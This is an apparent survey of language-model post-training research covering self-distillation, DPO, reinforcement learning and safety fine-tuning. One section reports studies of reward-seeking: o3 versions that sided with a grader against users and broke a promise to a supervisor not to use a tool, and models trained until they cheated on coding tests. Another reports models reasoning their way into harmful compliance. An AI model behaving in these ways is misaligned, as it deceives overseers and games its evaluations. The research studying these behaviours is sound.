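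$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t}),\; \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x, z, y_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Here z is the extra information, D is a divergence such as KL, and training treats the teacher's predictions as fixed. The idea is attractive because the teacher and the student reason alike and every token gets feedback. Early papers reported better results than reinforcement learning.

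*Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) examines whether the teacher's extra information reaches the student. The information does help the teacher solve problems. On hard problems that Qwen3-4B had failed 12 times in a row, a worked solution raised its accuracy from 1% to 64%. When the model had to continue from a student's mistake, the solution raised its success rate from 66% to 89%.

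But the same models were poor at noticing mistakes. Given the solution and a partial attempt containing an error, they flagged the error in only 13% to 25.5% of cases, depending on their size. The two larger models did worse with the solution than without it. Some of these failures were answers that the grading program could not read, and the student is trained on token probabilities rather than stated verdicts. However, the token probabilities didn't reliably separate right attempts from wrong ones either. A model can evidently reach the right answer by following the supplied solution without locating the error in the attempt.

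The student mostly picked up habits that Qwen3 already had in its thinking mode. The largest gains appeared when a teacher with thinking mode on scored a student with it off. When both used the same mode, there was no lasting gain. In the mixed setup, teachers given only the problem did better than teachers also given the solution, by 15 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 9 points for the 8-billion-parameter model.

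Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, reached the same conclusion about thinking mode and also found harm. They re-examined SDPO, a form of self-distillation whose published coding results came from the same problems it had trained on, with some of the tests held back. They trained on half the problems and tested on the other half. The changes on new problems, in percentage points, were:

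| Model | Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | +3.7 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | +4.9 | −0.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | +2.6 | −9.9 |

SDPO gained 17 to 18 points on the problems it had trained on, even when scored with unseen tests. It also produced fewer distinct solutions than GRPO, which suggests that the models were memorizing programs.

Training with SDPO on one subject could also lower scores in others. Training on chemistry questions raised Qwen3-8B's chemistry score from 41% to 78%, compared with 69% for GRPO. But the model's average score in biology, physics, materials science and tool use fell by 17 points with SDPO, while it rose by 2 with GRPO. Training on biology, physics or materials science had similar effects, but training on tool use did not.

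The student lost these skills even though it wrote all of its own training text, which qualifies the earlier evidence that fresh samples protect old skills. The direction of the feedback evidently matters too. Thinking Machines restored their company assistant using a fixed earlier version of the model as the teacher. SDPO's teacher changes along with the student, so it may not hold the student to its old behaviour.

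Adhinarta and colleagues also prove that a small step of self-distillation would move the student in the same direction as reinforcement learning if the informed teacher were the ideal policy, meaning the current student reweighted towards correct answers. In Qwen3 models, the actual self-distillation updates matched that direction less well than GRPO's did, and often pointed away from it.

Part of the harm may arise because an informed teacher, which has the solution in its prompt, has little need to write "wait" or "perhaps". Several studies that Adhinarta and colleagues cite found that training a student towards such a teacher suppresses these words, shortens the reasoning and makes the student worse at correcting itself. The student still needs to check its work, because it never has the solution when it is in use.

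This would also explain why the damage depends on the model. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of self-distillation, describes an experiment in which extra information lowered the accuracy of thinking models by up to 17% in relative terms but helped instruction-tuned models, which do less of this checking in the first place. The review considers information riskier the more it presupposes the solution, which makes error messages safer than complete answers. SDPO's coding teacher received both error messages and a complete correct program.

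## What do preferences and rewards add to demonstrations?

The SFT loss covers only demonstrated tokens, so developers can use it to show a model a correct solution to the baker's problem, but not to mark the line "84 − 36 = 58" as wrong. That line becomes less probable only as a side effect of making the demonstrated line more probable, and the loss falls just as much if the extra probability comes from a harmless alternative such as "That leaves 48 rolls."

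The loss also doesn't depend on how much harm an error does. If the model gives the demonstrated "48" and the demonstrated "rolls" a probability of 0.5 each, each adds 0.69 to the loss, even though a wrong number would make the answer wrong and "buns" in place of "rolls" would do no harm.

Preferences and rewards can carry this information. A preference pair marks one of two responses to the same prompt as better. A reward scores a single response, so rewards can also show how much better one response is than another.

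### From a reward to a loss on pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a widely used way to train on pairs. Its derivation starts from reinforcement learning with a penalty on drift:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

Here π_ref is a fixed reference model, normally the model after SFT, and a larger β keeps the trained policy closer to it. As in Chen and colleagues' analysis of forgetting, the best policy under this objective reweights the reference by the reward. In full, it is

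$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it in practice. Fortunately, comparisons don't require it. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, sets the probability that a judge prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ at σ(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)), with σ(m) = 1/(1+e^{−m}). Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. When we substitute the formula for the reward, the two Z terms cancel. Making the recorded preferences as probable as possible then means minimizing

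$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. As Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) explain in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, it is at heart a classification problem, in which the policy's own log-probabilities play the part of the reward. If m stands for the margin, the quantity inside σ, the gradient is

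$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big)\right].$$

Each update therefore combines an SFT step on the preferred response with a reversed SFT step on the rejected one, and both steps shrink as the margin grows.

Take a weak student that has just written "7 × 12 = 84 rolls." It gives the correct next line, "84 − 36 = 48", a probability of 0.20, and the wrong line, "84 − 36 = 58", a probability of 0.40. Before training, the student is identical to the reference, so the margin is 0 and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. With β at 0.1, training might lead to either of these outcomes:

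| | Right line | Wrong line | Everything else | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.693 |
| Outcome A | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.555 |
| Outcome B | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.555 |

The loss is the same in both outcomes because it depends only on the ratio of the two lines' probabilities, which has grown 20-fold. But in outcome B the right line has become half as likely as before, and most of the probability has gone to lines that appear in no pair. This can easily happen when two responses share most of their words, since an update that suppresses one tends to suppress the other.

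In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 21 sets of response pairs. In each pair, the preferred response came from a larger Qwen model than the rejected one. Only two sets made the model worse. In both, the preferred responses came from a 72-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a model with 32 or 14 billion. During training on these two sets, the preferred and rejected responses both became less probable. Geng and colleagues suspect that both were much better than what the 8-billion-parameter model would write, so lowering their probability suppressed good behaviour.

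### Pairs that differ at one step

The two lines in the example follow the same prefix, and developers can build such pairs deliberately. They take a failed attempt, find its first wrong step, and resample from just before that step to get a continuation that reaches the right answer. The shared prefix has the same probability in both responses, so it drops out of the loss.

Pairs of complete, independently written solutions isolate the error less precisely. After "58 rolls left", the line "58 ÷ 4 = 14.5" is correct arithmetic, but DPO lowers its probability along with that of the mistake. DPO may also lower the probability of a correct first line in the worse solution because the better solution worded it differently.

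Developers can look for the first wrong step without a human reader by having the model finish the solution several times from the end of each line. Suppose nine of ten completions succeed after the first line, but only one of ten after "58 rolls left". The second line is then probably the first wrong step, and the drop of 80 percentage points estimates how much the error matters. After "48 buns left", the success rate would hardly change. These estimates require many extra samples, and with only ten per line they are rough. The DPO loss also uses only which of the two continuations is preferred, so the size of the drop doesn't affect training unless developers use it to choose or weight the pairs.

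### Good data, weak data and the gap between them

Most evidence on whether pairs teach more than demonstrations comes from pairs of complete responses. The cleanest comparison applies SFT to the preferred responses alone and DPO to the same responses paired with worse ones. Geng and colleagues ran it with preferred responses that were no better than the student's own. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented models, ran it on long reasoning traces:

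| Student | Preferred responses from | Rejected responses from | Before | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | weaker models | still weaker responses | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 8B | weaker models | still weaker responses | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 8B | itself | Llama 3B | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

The figures are average scores on eight tests for the Llama models and on ten for OLMo 3. SFT lowered the average in every row, while DPO raised it.

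Geng and colleagues call this delta learning, because the model learns from the difference (delta) between two responses, and neither has to be good. They illustrate it with a trivial skill, writing section headings in bold. A small Llama model wrote 5.9 headings per response. SFT on responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs where the preferred response had three headings and the other had two raised it to 81, and nearly every word became a heading. When they reversed the preference, the number fell to 1.1.

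To see why this can work, suppose a model's skill is how far it points in the right direction, with the student at 0.8, the better teacher at 0.5 and the worse one at 0.3. Imitating the better teacher pulls the student back towards 0.5. The difference between the teachers still points the right way, by 0.2, so a step along it can improve the student. Geng and colleagues prove a result of this kind for logistic regression, a simple classifier. The teachers also make errors in other directions, but in a model with many dimensions these rarely line up with the student's own errors. With too much training, though, the teachers' errors begin to dominate. The difference gives a direction but no stopping point, as the 81 headings illustrate, and the OLMo 3 developers also found that they had to stop DPO early.

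The result holds at a practical scale. Geng and colleagues took the SFT version of Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and trained it to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average score on 11 tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tülu 3's original preference pairs, which relied on much larger models and on GPT-4o as the judge, had raised the average to 63.0.

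The failure of SFT in the OLMo 3 row needs a different explanation, because the preferred responses came from a model that averaged 83.2 on the same tests, far above the student. *Olmo 3* conjectures that the student had already learned from better examples in its first round of SFT, which used more than two million. The failure could also be the temporary dip that Ren and colleagues observed when a model starts to learn a new style of reasoning, and a longer run might have overcome it. DPO raised the score on AIME 2025 from 58.8 to 66.3 but lowered the score on IFEval from 79.7 to 75.2.

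It is less clear what a model learns from the difference when the task is reasoning. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, had one model write several solutions to each of 3,500 mathematics problems and built pairs with every combination of right and wrong answers. The student scored about 71.1% before DPO and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards. Training it to prefer right answers to wrong ones worked best, but even the reverse gave a small gain. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. That doesn't quite follow, since solutions with wrong answers should on average contain worse reasoning too. The gains of one or two points in all four conditions could also come from something the conditions share, such as further exposure to the problems. Pairing solutions at random would have tested this.

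Their other evidence is stronger. A language model graded how well each step in a solution followed from the last. Training on the 5,000 pairs of solutions with the largest difference in this grade worked at least as well as training on all 16,500.

DPO can also fail for reasons unrelated to the preference pairs. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that routes each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. At first, DPO on OLMo 3's pairs made the model less accurate than it had been after SFT. The developers found that a mechanism for spreading work evenly among the experts had changed the main expert for 54% of tokens. Turning the mechanism off reduced this to 5%, and the model kept its reasoning ability.

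### Why fresh samples help

In all these experiments, developers wrote the pairs before training began, often with other models. DPO on a fixed set is therefore off-policy in the same sense as SFT. It can train the student against a bad response only if that response is in the set, and the set may not include the student's typical mistakes. This may be why SimPO, a close relative of DPO, caused about as much forgetting as SFT in *RL's Razor*.

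Iterative DPO, also called online DPO, keeps the loss and renews the pairs:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Rank them, either with a reward model or by checking their answers.
3. Pair the best response with the worst.
4. Train on these pairs with DPO, using the model that wrote them as the reference.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new model.

Swamy and colleagues compared fixed and fresh pairs on summarization, using small open Pythia models. They used the same human preferences to run ordinary DPO and to train a reward model, which then ranked 25 fresh summaries of each text. Both versions started from the same SFT model and used the same settings and number of updates. Training on fresh pairs produced clearly better summaries, as judged by GPT-4o. It also improved a model that had already been through ordinary DPO. The lead stayed at 10 to 12 percentage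 points when they varied the amount of preference data.

This is puzzling because the fresh summaries came with no new human judgements. The reward model had learned from the same pairs as the policy, and the data-processing inequality implies that processing those pairs cannot add information about human preferences. Swamy and colleagues also prove that the two routes lead to the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same rewards and training finds the exact optimum.

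Tajwar and colleagues suggested in 2024 that the responses a reward model scores highest may lie outside the original pairs, where only a method that samples can reach them. This assumes that reward models judge unfamiliar text better than policies do. Swamy and colleagues found that they do, but that they also judge familiar text better, which still leaves the advantage unexplained. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for fresh summaries hardly helped, so the advantage doesn't seem to come from having more training examples. The penalty on drift can't explain it either, since both versions used the same one.

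Their own answer is that checking is often easier to learn than generating. In the Game of 24, finding 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) from 3, 3, 8 and 8 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in seconds that the result is 24. A limited set of preferences may be enough to learn a simple rule for recognizing good responses, yet far too small to determine what to write at every position. Once training has found such a rule, reinforcement learning only has to search among the policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas DPO on fixed pairs has to search among all policies.

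If this is right, the lead should disappear when checking is as hard as generating. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. In the first, the summaries were only two words long, and fresh pairs improved the win rate by about one point at most. In the second, the reward was word overlap with a particular human-written summary. A model can't judge that overlap without in effect knowing the summary, and if it knew the summary it could write it. Fresh pairs gave no improvement in this case.

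Exposure bias, an older explanation, could also account for the first test's result, because a two-word summary leaves almost no room for it. The second test is better evidence because it kept summaries at their usual length. Swamy and colleagues set exposure bias aside partly because a language model normally can't take back what it has written. Reasoning models can in effect do so by writing "wait" and correcting themselves, so practice on their own prefixes may also matter for them.

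### Rewards from checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, developers often don't need to train a reward model, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one or run tests on the code. For this kind of reinforcement learning, the OLMo 3 developers used a version of GRPO, which calculates an attempt's advantage by subtracting the average reward for a group of attempts at the same problem from that attempt's reward. An update makes every token of the attempt more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Clipping limits how much any token's probability can change at once.

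If two of eight attempts at the baker's problem are right, each right attempt has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and each wrong one has −0.25. Tokens that make no difference to the answer appear in both right and wrong attempts, so the updates to their probabilities roughly cancel over many groups. Tokens that tend to make the answer wrong become less probable. Unlike SFT, the reward can therefore reflect how much an error matters.

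*Olmo 3* tested combinations of the three methods on its 7-billion-parameter model, with one run of each:

| Training | Ten-test average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, then DPO, then RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO and RL each improved on SFT, and combining them gave the best average. Only RL raised the IFEval score, which makes sense because RL rewarded the model directly for meeting the kind of constraints IFEval tests. On IFBench, which tests unfamiliar constraints, the finished model scored 41.6%, compared with 30.0% after SFT and 28.3% after DPO.

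### Demonstrations first, or rewards alone?

All four OLMo 3 models began with SFT, so the table can't tell us whether RL needs it. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, tested this on models that could already follow instructions. They used 5,000 DeepSeek-R1 traces for SFT and 20,000 other problems for RL in mathematics, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. For tool use they used 500 traces, 5,000 tasks for RL and a smaller Llama model. The scores, in percent, were:

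| Training | AMC | AIME24 | AIME25 | MMLU-Pro | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8 | 11.7 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 46.2 |
| Best SFT | 55.9 | 15.8 | 15.2 | 38.4 | 69.8 |
| RL alone | 52.1 | 13.2 | 8.5 | 45.8 | 77.1 |
| One pass of SFT, then RL | 52.5 | 11.9 | 11.6 | 44.6 | 77.2 |
| Best SFT, then RL | 58.4 | 17.1 | 16.3 | 51.3 | 76.1 |
| CHORD | 62.5 | 18.2 | 17.2 | 56.2 | 78.5 |

(AMC is an easier mathematics contest than AIME.) Thorough SFT before RL did better than RL alone in mathematics, but slightly worse in tool use. In a separate experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, RL alone beat SFT followed by RL, whether SFT used 10,000 examples or 40,000. The comparison in the table favours SFT somewhat, because the researchers chose the best SFT version by its score on the test itself.

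SFT had a lasting effect on how the models reasoned. The average mathematics answer was 1,423 tokens long after RL alone, 1,322 after one pass of SFT followed by RL, and 4,830 after thorough SFT followed by RL. Thorough SFT had evidently taught the model R1's long style of reasoning, and much of it remained after RL. Long reasoning probably helps more in mathematics than in choosing the right tool, which would explain the split in the results.

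CHORD, the method that Wenhao Zhang and colleagues propose, avoids separate stages by adding the two losses together:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\mu)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

In the version shown in the table, μ is 0.1 and each demonstrated token has a weight of p(1−p), where p is the model's probability for that token. The weight is highest at p = 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1, so the demonstrations have the most influence where the model is uncertain. Like DFT, however, this weighting does little to teach a step that the model would almost never take.

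### Few signals, and a grader to please

Rewards provide far less feedback per token than demonstrations. OLMo 3's attempts averaged about 14,600 tokens during RL, and each received a single reward. Like rejection sampling, RL also reinforces bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and the model learns nothing from problems it never solves. It also learns nothing from problems it always solves, because every advantage in the group is then zero.

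Generating these attempts also takes a lot of compute. For its 32-billion-parameter model, the OLMo 3 team used 20 servers to write attempts and 8 to update the model, and the 8 spent three-quarters of their time waiting for attempts.

Training with rewards can only be as good as the grader. In the OLMo 3 experiments, training a model only on checkable instructions raised its IFEval score but lowered its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges general chat responses. Mixing in other tasks, including chat graded by a language model, prevented the drop.

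A subtler problem arises if the model learns to seek the grader's approval in general. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks approval behaves exactly like one that does what they intend. Both earn full reward, so training does not favour one over the other.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of an RL run that included no safety training, and fine-tuned two copies of each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of code and OpenAI leaders who want another, and the other copy's documents swapped the two styles. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences. If a copy's coding style followed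 the grader's supposed preference, that was evidence of reward-seeking.

Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the models became more likely during the RL run to side with the grader against each of users, OpenAI's leaders and European law. Their choices changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other, so later versions probably weren't simply better at absorbing the documents.

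The same method also affected honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then finish the job only by using it. A late version of o3 broke the promise in 87% of runs when the documents described a grader that rewards finished tasks, and in 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. An early version broke it in 40% and 24% of runs, respectively. The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what it had learned about the grader.

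These results come from a single RL run and mostly short programming tasks, and the invented documents could have changed the models in other ways. But the method also detected a change in models that Redwood Research, a safety organization, had trained with RL until they cheated on coding tests. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style grew from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The invented documents contained nothing about cheating on tests, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, seems to have learned a much broader habit of pleasing the grader from training that rewarded one kind of cheating.

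## Can demonstrations make a reasoning model safe without weakening its reasoning?

Developers want a model that reasons well and declines to help with serious harm. SFT can improve either one while weakening the other.

### Better reasoning, weaker refusals

Ren and colleagues tested their models on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests, with GPT-4.1 grading the responses. Before training, their 14-billion-parameter model gave a clearly harmful response to 20% of the requests. This figure rose to 54% after the eight passes of SFT on long mathematics traces that had improved the model's reasoning. It rose to only 23% after SFT on the same problems and final solutions without the thinking. Both training sets contained only mathematics, so the larger increase seems to come from the long reasoning rather than the subject.

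Before training, the model often refused in a sentence or two. After training on long traces, it tended to open with a warning, give a reason to help (for instance, that the request might be educational) and then provide harmful details with caveats. A keyword search found such justifications in 6% of responses before training, 31% after training on short solutions and 67% after training on long traces. Ren and colleagues suggest that long traces teach the model to look for a way around every obstacle, including its own reluctance to answer. If so, the model becomes less safe because it generalizes this persistence to harmful requests.

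During the long-trace run, justifications and harmful responses rose together (a correlation of 0.98), but Ren and colleagues caution that this doesn't show that one caused the other. Longer responses have more room for a justifying phrase. Training on short solutions also made justifications five times as common while hardly affecting how often the model complied.

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) found a similar effect without any change in training. On questions about deception, Qwen3-8B scored 0.90 out of 1 for safety with thinking off and 0.71 with thinking on. Some of that drop may come from unsafe text in the thinking, since an R1-distilled model scored worse when the grader read its whole response than when the grader read only the final answer.

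### The safety tax

Developers can restore refusals with another round of SFT, this time on harmful requests paired with safe responses. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured what this does to reasoning. They started with s1.1-32B, a Qwen model that had learned long reasoning through SFT, and trained it for five passes on 1,000 safety examples. In one set, DirectRefusal, a short fixed thought precedes every refusal. The other was a sample from SafeChain, which has long reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model. The reasoning score is the average of AIME24, GPQA and MATH500:

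| Model | Reasoning | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Huang and colleagues call the loss of reasoning the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it formally. If J(θ) is the model's reasoning performance and θ₀ its parameters before safety training, then

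$$\text{safety tax} = \max\big(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big).$$

After fine-tuning on DirectRefusal, s1.1-32B lost more reasoning ability than it had gained from learning to reason at length. Both training sets contained only harmful requests, so they included no ordinary problems that would help the model retain its earlier skill.

The tax is not inevitable, however. Jia and colleagues trained two models on three safety datasets, all with long traces, and also tried reinforcement learning with a reward model. In their results, refusals are the share of risky requests in a test called AIR-Bench that the model declined, and reasoning is the average of GPQA-Diamond, MATH500 and two years of AIME:

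| Training | R1-distilled 7B: refusals | Reasoning | Qwen3 8B: refusals | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 54.5% | 40% | 67.7% |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 41% | 50.6% | 43% | 59.9% |
| SFT on SafeChain | 25% | 52.7% | 29% | 64.7% |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 59% | 54.5% | 51% | 68.1% |
| RL on STAR-1's prompts | 66% | 55.9% | 58% | 68.5% |

SFT on STAR-1 made both models safer without reducing their average reasoning performance, although another model, DeepSeek-R1, had written the traces. SFT on SafeChain made both models worse at reasoning and no safer. Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to STAR-1's stricter filtering. The amount of training may also matter. Five passes over STAR-1's 1,000 examples in batches of 256 take about 20 updates, while even a single pass over SafeChain's roughly 40,000 examples takes more than 150.

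The learning rate could be another factor. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, also trained for five passes on STAR-1, but at ten times Jia and colleagues' learning rate. The average reasoning score of their model, s1.1-7B, fell from 57.8% to 40.7%. The two studies used different models and tests, but the contrast fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that gentler training can prevent much of the forgetting blamed on SFT.

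### Rewriting borrowed refusals

Huang and colleagues suspected that the data-model gap caused the tax. Training on SafeChain lowered the GPQA score of an R1-distilled model, a relative of the model that wrote the traces, by only 1 point. The score fell by 7 points for s1.1-32B and by 8 for LIMO, a similar model. Safety also improved less in the R1-distilled model than in s1.1-32B, which might explain its smaller loss. But LIMO lost 8 points without becoming any safer.

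An unfamiliar style may also limit what a model gains. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, STAR-1 raised an R1-distilled model's score on AttaQ, another safety test, by 0.39. It raised the score of IBM's Granite model, which found the text harder to predict, by only 0.02. (Granite had less room to improve, but the R1-distilled model finished ahead of it.)

Xie and colleagues tested the idea by having the model put each borrowed reasoning trace and answer into its own words before training. They kept the original wherever the rewrite ran past 5,000 tokens or commented on the task instead of doing it. The third dataset here, R1-ACT, follows a fixed three-part structure:

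| Training data | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten | Safety, original text | Safety, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Before safety training, the model scored 57.8% on reasoning and 38.3% on safety. Rewriting reduced the loss in reasoning performance with all three datasets but never eliminated it. It helped least with STAR-1, which already contains varied reasoning, so much of the gain on the other two may come from replacing a rigid template with actual reasoning rather than from a more familiar style.

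Xie and colleagues also report that reasoning declined more when the trained model's answers to mathematics problems were less similar to its original answers. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model whose reasoning has deteriorated will write different answers whatever caused the deterioration.

### Letting the model write its own refusals

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, go further and use no borrowed responses at all. Their method, ThinkSafe, has four steps:

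1. Give the model harmful requests, each with an added instruction that the request is harmful and the model should refuse.
2. Give it harmless requests without the instruction.
3. Discard every response that a separate safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, marks as unsafe.
4. Remove the added instruction and fine-tune the model on the remaining pairs with the ordinary SFT loss.

The argument for this is a close relative of Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem about correct answers. Let π₀ be the starting model, a the probability that its response to some request passes the filter, and π₀⁺ the distribution of its responses that pass. For any target distribution r made up only of passing responses,

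$$\mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,\pi_0) = \log\frac{1}{a} + \mathrm{KL}(r\,\|\,\pi_0^+).$$

The log term is the same for every target, and the other term is zero only when r equals π₀⁺, so the safe target closest to the starting model is the model's own filtered output.

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 80% of the time, refuses with an explanation 15% of the time and refuses curtly 5% of the time. If training removes the compliance and keeps the model's own refusals in their original 3:1 ratio, the KL is log(1/0.2), or 1.61. If the model learns to match a teacher that always refuses curtly, the KL is log(1/0.05), or 3.00.

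A model that rarely refuses would produce few usable examples, which is why ThinkSafe adds the instruction. But the instruction can change the mix of refusals. If it made both kinds equally common, the KL would be 1.75, still well below the teacher's. For the whole dataset, Seanie Lee and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{teacher}} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{ThinkSafe}} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{\text{harmless}} + \lambda\,\big(G_{\text{harmful}} - D\big),$$

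where λ is the share of harmful requests, each G is the teacher's average distance from the model's own filtered responses, and D is the distortion from the instruction. ThinkSafe has the smaller KL unless D is large. A small KL on these prompts still doesn't guarantee that the model will keep its reasoning ability on others.

Their experiments compared ThinkSafe with SFT on text from a much larger teacher. In each cell, the number before the slash is a safety error rate, which averages harmful responses on three tests with refusals of harmless requests on a fourth. The number after it is the average reasoning score. Both are percentages:

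| Student | Before | SafeChain | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48 / 45 | 45 / 40 | 42 / 42 | 30 / 44 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 35 / 65 | 38 / 61 | 26 / 65 | 17 / 64 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23 / 74 | 32 / 74 | 20 / 75 | 5 / 77 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20 / 76 | 29 / 79 | 15 / 79 | 5 / 78 |
| R1-distilled 8B | 39 / 68 | 34 / 64 | 14 / 65 | 19 / 68 |

ThinkSafe made every model safer and lowered reasoning scores by at most one point. The comparison with SafeChain is the fairest, because both methods used the same prompts and the same number of passes. Since ThinkSafe is also SFT on a fixed dataset, generated once before training, its results suggest that the drop in reasoning from safety training is due more to using demonstrations from other sources than to the SFT loss.

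The data-model gap doesn't predict the tax reliably, though. Qwen3 1.7B had a perplexity of 7.35 on STAR-1's text and 1.55 on its own, yet it kept its reasoning ability about equally well after training on either. Qwen3 8B improved at reasoning after training on the teacher's text.

Swapping training data between two small models provides better evidence for the gap. Seanie Lee and colleagues had Qwen3 1.7B and an R1-distilled 1.5B model each write a ThinkSafe dataset, then trained each model on the other's. Qwen3's reasoning score fell by 22.6 points. The R1-distilled model also got worse at reasoning after training on data from Qwen3, the stronger model, so worse answers from a weaker model can't explain both losses. A pair of larger models showed the same pattern.

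Training on the model's own text does not always preserve its reasoning either. When Seanie Lee and colleagues removed the thinking from the refusals but left it in the harmless responses, Qwen3 4B's reasoning score fell from 77% to 58%. They suspect that switching between thinking and not thinking disrupts the model's usual behavior. This would help explain why DirectRefusal harmed reasoning so much in the earlier experiments.

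All these runs used LoRA, which limits how much training can change the model. With LoRA, DirectRefusal lowered the reasoning score of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by only 0.3 points, whereas Huang and colleagues' full fine-tuning lowered that of s1.1-32B by 31 points. ThinkSafe also requires a model that can already recognize harm when told to look for it. A model without earlier safety training might be unable to produce good refusals.

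### Rewards and token-by-token feedback

On the smallest Qwen3 model, Seanie Lee and colleagues also tried GRPO, with the safety classifier's rating as the main reward. It reached a safety error rate of 37% and a reasoning score of 45.7%, compared with 30% and 44.0% for ThinkSafe. GRPO took 21.3 hours, while ThinkSafe took about 3, including the time to generate the data. When Lee and colleagues replaced ThinkSafe's loss on harmless responses with a KL term that kept the model close to its original predictions, its results improved to 26% and 45.5% in about three and a half hours. The comparison covers only one very small model, and Jia and colleagues' reinforcement learning did better than SFT on both safety and reasoning. *SAVeR²* uses SFT to teach the model to reason about safety, then trains it by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

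On-policy self-distillation can also teach refusals by giving the teacher an instruction to refuse as its extra information. On the smallest Qwen3 model, this method scored 29% and 45.7% but took 37 hours.

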